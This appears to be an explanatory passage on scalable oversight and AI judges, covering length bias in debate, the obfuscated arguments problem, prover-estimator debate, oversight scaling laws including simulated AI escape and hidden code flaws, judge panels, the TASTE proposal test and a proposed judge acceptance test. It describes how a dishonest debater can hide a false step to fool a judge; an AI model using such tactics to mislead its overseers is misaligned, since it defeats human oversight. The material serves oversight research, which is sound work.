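In a debate, an opponent can tell the judge that five of the other side's points are one point reworded, or that a long passage is irrelevant. When a model writes alone for a judge, there is no opponent to point out these problems.

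When a model debates copies of itself, both sides learn the same tactics, so neither wins more often by writing more. But if the judge favours length, a debater that stops padding will lose to one that continues, so both sides' arguments will get longer. A word limit prevents this, though debaters can still fill the space with many weak points instead of one strong one.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates about long texts. Judges answered more accurately with the trained debaters, but training consultants produced no such gain. This is evidence against the worry that training debaters to win mainly teaches them to mislead the judge. It doesn't rule out a drift towards volume, because accuracy can rise while arguments become more repetitive.

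Longer arguments are sometimes better, because an honest debater may need several paragraphs to explain why a short, plausible claim is false. A judge that penalised every extra sentence would favour the false claim, as would too tight a word limit.

### What the guarantees for debate assume

Irving and colleagues supported their 2018 proposal for debate with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check short, simple steps can settle questions in the class NP if one adviser presents a proof. If two debaters argue instead and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class.

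The gain comes from narrowing the dispute. One debater makes a claim and breaks it into parts, the other picks the part it rejects, and they repeat this until a single step remains. The judge checks only that step, so it never has to compare two long cases, and in the theorem's setting a preference for length can't affect the outcome. The theorem does require the judge to be right about the final step. Its judge is quite unlike a language model that reads a whole transcript and chooses the side it finds more convincing.

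The theorem also assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this assumption can fail and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If it can challenge only one step, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. In the other 99% of cases, the judge checks a true step and sides with the dishonest debater.

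Even a judge with no length bias would make this mistake. Here the argument's length hides a weakness, and removing padding wouldn't help because every step appears to be needed.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The two debaters have different roles:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to say which one is false.
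3. The prover picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate repeats on that claim until it is simple enough for the judge to check.

In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the estimator doesn't have to accept the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that the probability for a particular step is wrong. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't do this reliably.

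An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. This result requires stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the overall answer much. A chain of 100 necessary steps isn't stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on so many near-certainties at once, and it may not have one for every true claim. The protocol also needs a judge that is right about the simplest claims.

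### Can weaker judges keep up with stronger models?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models become more capable. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. Each model got a separate Elo rating for each role, and the overseer's chance of winning is:

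1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their Chatbot Arena ratings. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, rise steadily with general ability, and level off when further gains no longer helped.

Debate had the most favourable results for oversight. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about the same. Results were similar on two other datasets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither role changed much with ability. In a game about hidden flaws in code, by contrast, greater ability helped the attackers much more than the overseers.

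These results suggest that better judges may be hard to fool even when the debaters also improve. They don't show that better judges are less influenced by length, because the experiment didn't vary length. Soumik found a larger length bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro than in the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Chatbot Arena ratings may contain a length bias too.

Engels and colleagues also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If three steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. Smaller gaps between models make each step more likely to succeed, but they also require more steps.

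"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" calculates the chance that oversight succeeds when the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. With the best number of steps, the chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code flaws and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. The chances were lower for stronger systems. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that guesses between two sides is right half the time. The calculation also leaves out any bias shared by successive overseers, which could carry an error through every step.

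### Panels of model judges

A panel of model judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three share a preference for longer answers, a majority vote won't correct it.

Ma and colleagues tested two ways of combining judges. In one, a judge gave a verdict on two answers and then discussed it with a critic for three rounds. In the other, a meta-judge read several judges' verdicts and either selected the best or wrote its own. To test for length bias, the researchers lengthened the second answer and measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The table shows this share on MT-Bench when the critic was a copy of the judge, and when a meta-judge wrote its own verdict after reading those of all four models.

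| Judge | Alone | After one round with a critic | After three rounds | As meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 63.7% | 59.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.0% | 66.5% | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

One round with a critic lowered consistency by about 6 to 8 points, and further rounds did not reliably restore it. The meta-judge was about as consistent as a single judge. Across all the biases they tested, including position bias, Ma and colleagues found a small overall drop for meta-judges, typically within 2%. They conclude that debate amplifies bias and that meta-judges are resistant to it.

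The first half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. A verdict counts as inconsistent whether it moves towards the padded answer or away from it, and some verdicts change just because the model is run again. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which would make verdicts less stable whatever the researchers had changed. Consistency also fell in the tests of other biases. Discussion may therefore have added noise as well as bias, and we can't separate the two using these figures.

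Discussion could also help less here than in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, because the critic had no information that the judge lacked. All four models are several generations old.

### Choosing between safety proposals

If AI systems are to do research on AI safety, a person or a model has to decide which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer.

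Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals of about 280 words each. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. Without discussion and filtering, agreement was only 53%, so most pairs of proposals were hard for people to judge too.

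The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, averaging about 52%. Baig and colleagues describe the top score, from Claude Fable 5, as narrowly above chance and the others as no better than guessing. Fable 5's score may also be due to chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 guessing models would be expected to score about 60%. The pairs also share proposals, some of which appear ten times, so they contain less information than 92 independent pairs would. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. This improvement is better evidence of real ability, but it was measured on the same pairs.

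The researchers identified two causes of failure. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the stated probability by 25 points on average in the least consistent model, and by 4 points in Fable 5. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid that question, five models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

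Another result resembles the gap between recognising a good answer and adopting it. The same five models rated which proposal in each pair was more novel, and their ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but only −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own preferences. The models could thus identify a quality associated with the researchers' choices, but it had little influence on their own choices.

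In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so newer models had not closed the gap. A score far enough below chance would mean that a model systematically picks what researchers reject, which is worse than picking at random. But on a test of this size, a score slightly below 50% could be bad luck.

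Models that judge proposals poorly can still be good researchers. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments on eight AI research problems while another agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human experts to reach the same score. But a model that designs experiments can see the results and correct itself, while a judge of proposals has to predict which project will be worthwhile.

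The human standard also has limits. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might change both the researchers' preferences and the models' predictions.

These results don't show that models prefer volume. The proposals were fairly short, and the experiment did not vary their length, repeat their arguments or add independent evidence. The results show a broader problem, because a model with no length bias could still fail this test. Removing that bias from a judge might still leave it unable to choose between research projects.

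### An acceptance test for a judge

A developer who wants to rely on a judge needs to catch two opposite faults, counting copies as evidence and ignoring real corroboration. The first part of a test can use reports whose reliability is known. A weak report is right 60% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a strong one is right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, a judge should give these probabilities to the answer the reports support:

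| Evidence | Weak reports | Strong reports |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| One report, padded to four times its length | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| One report and three copies or rewordings of it | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Four independent reports | 0.84 | 0.996 |

The prompt should state where each report came from. A reasonable pass mark is an average within 3 percentage points of the correct figure in every cell, with enough trials that the 95% confidence interval also falls within that range.

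The judge should then be tested on conflicting evidence. If one strong report favours A and four copies of a weak one favour B, the judge should give A a probability of 0.73. If the four weak reports are independent, it should give A only 0.44 and choose B. To get both cases right, the judge must distinguish copies from independent reports. A judge that treats copies as independent will choose B both times, and one that counts only one report per side will choose A both times.

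The best models would probably pass this part, since two of them almost matched the exact posterior in Shao and colleagues' test. The second part therefore has to use ordinary prose. Researchers can take arguments that experts have checked and damage a copy of each by removing a premise or introducing an error. The judge compares the two versions and should choose the sound one every time in each of four conditions: with both as written, with padding added to the sound version, with padding added to the damaged version, and with the damaged version's main point repeated in new words.

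The judge should see each comparison in both orders. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of how well AI agents choose between options, counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. A judge that guesses at random would then score 25% instead of 50%. The judge should also see some prompts twice, unchanged, to show how often its verdict varies by chance.

To pass, a judge should choose the sound version in both orders in at least 90% of the original pairs, and padding or repetition should wrongly change fewer than 5 in 100 verdicts beyond those that would change by chance. If a judge makes no such errors, 59 independent pairs are enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. If it makes a few errors, the test will need several hundred pairs.

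The prose test also needs a condition in which adding text should make one side more convincing. The researchers can make two versions of a balanced pair, adding a second, independent reason to one side in the first version and a rewording of that side's existing reason in the second. Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratios, but the judge should move towards that side after the new reason and stay where it was after the rewording. A judge that has only learned to distrust long answers will fail to move towards the side with the new reason.

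Finally, the developer has to repeat the test after using the judge in training, because the trained model may have found a weakness that the original examples didn't cover. Editors who don't know the scores can remove repetition and padding from a sample of the new answers while keeping every reason and piece of evidence. The judge then scores both versions. If the edited answers lose most of the reward gained in training, the judge fails the test, regardless of its earlier results.
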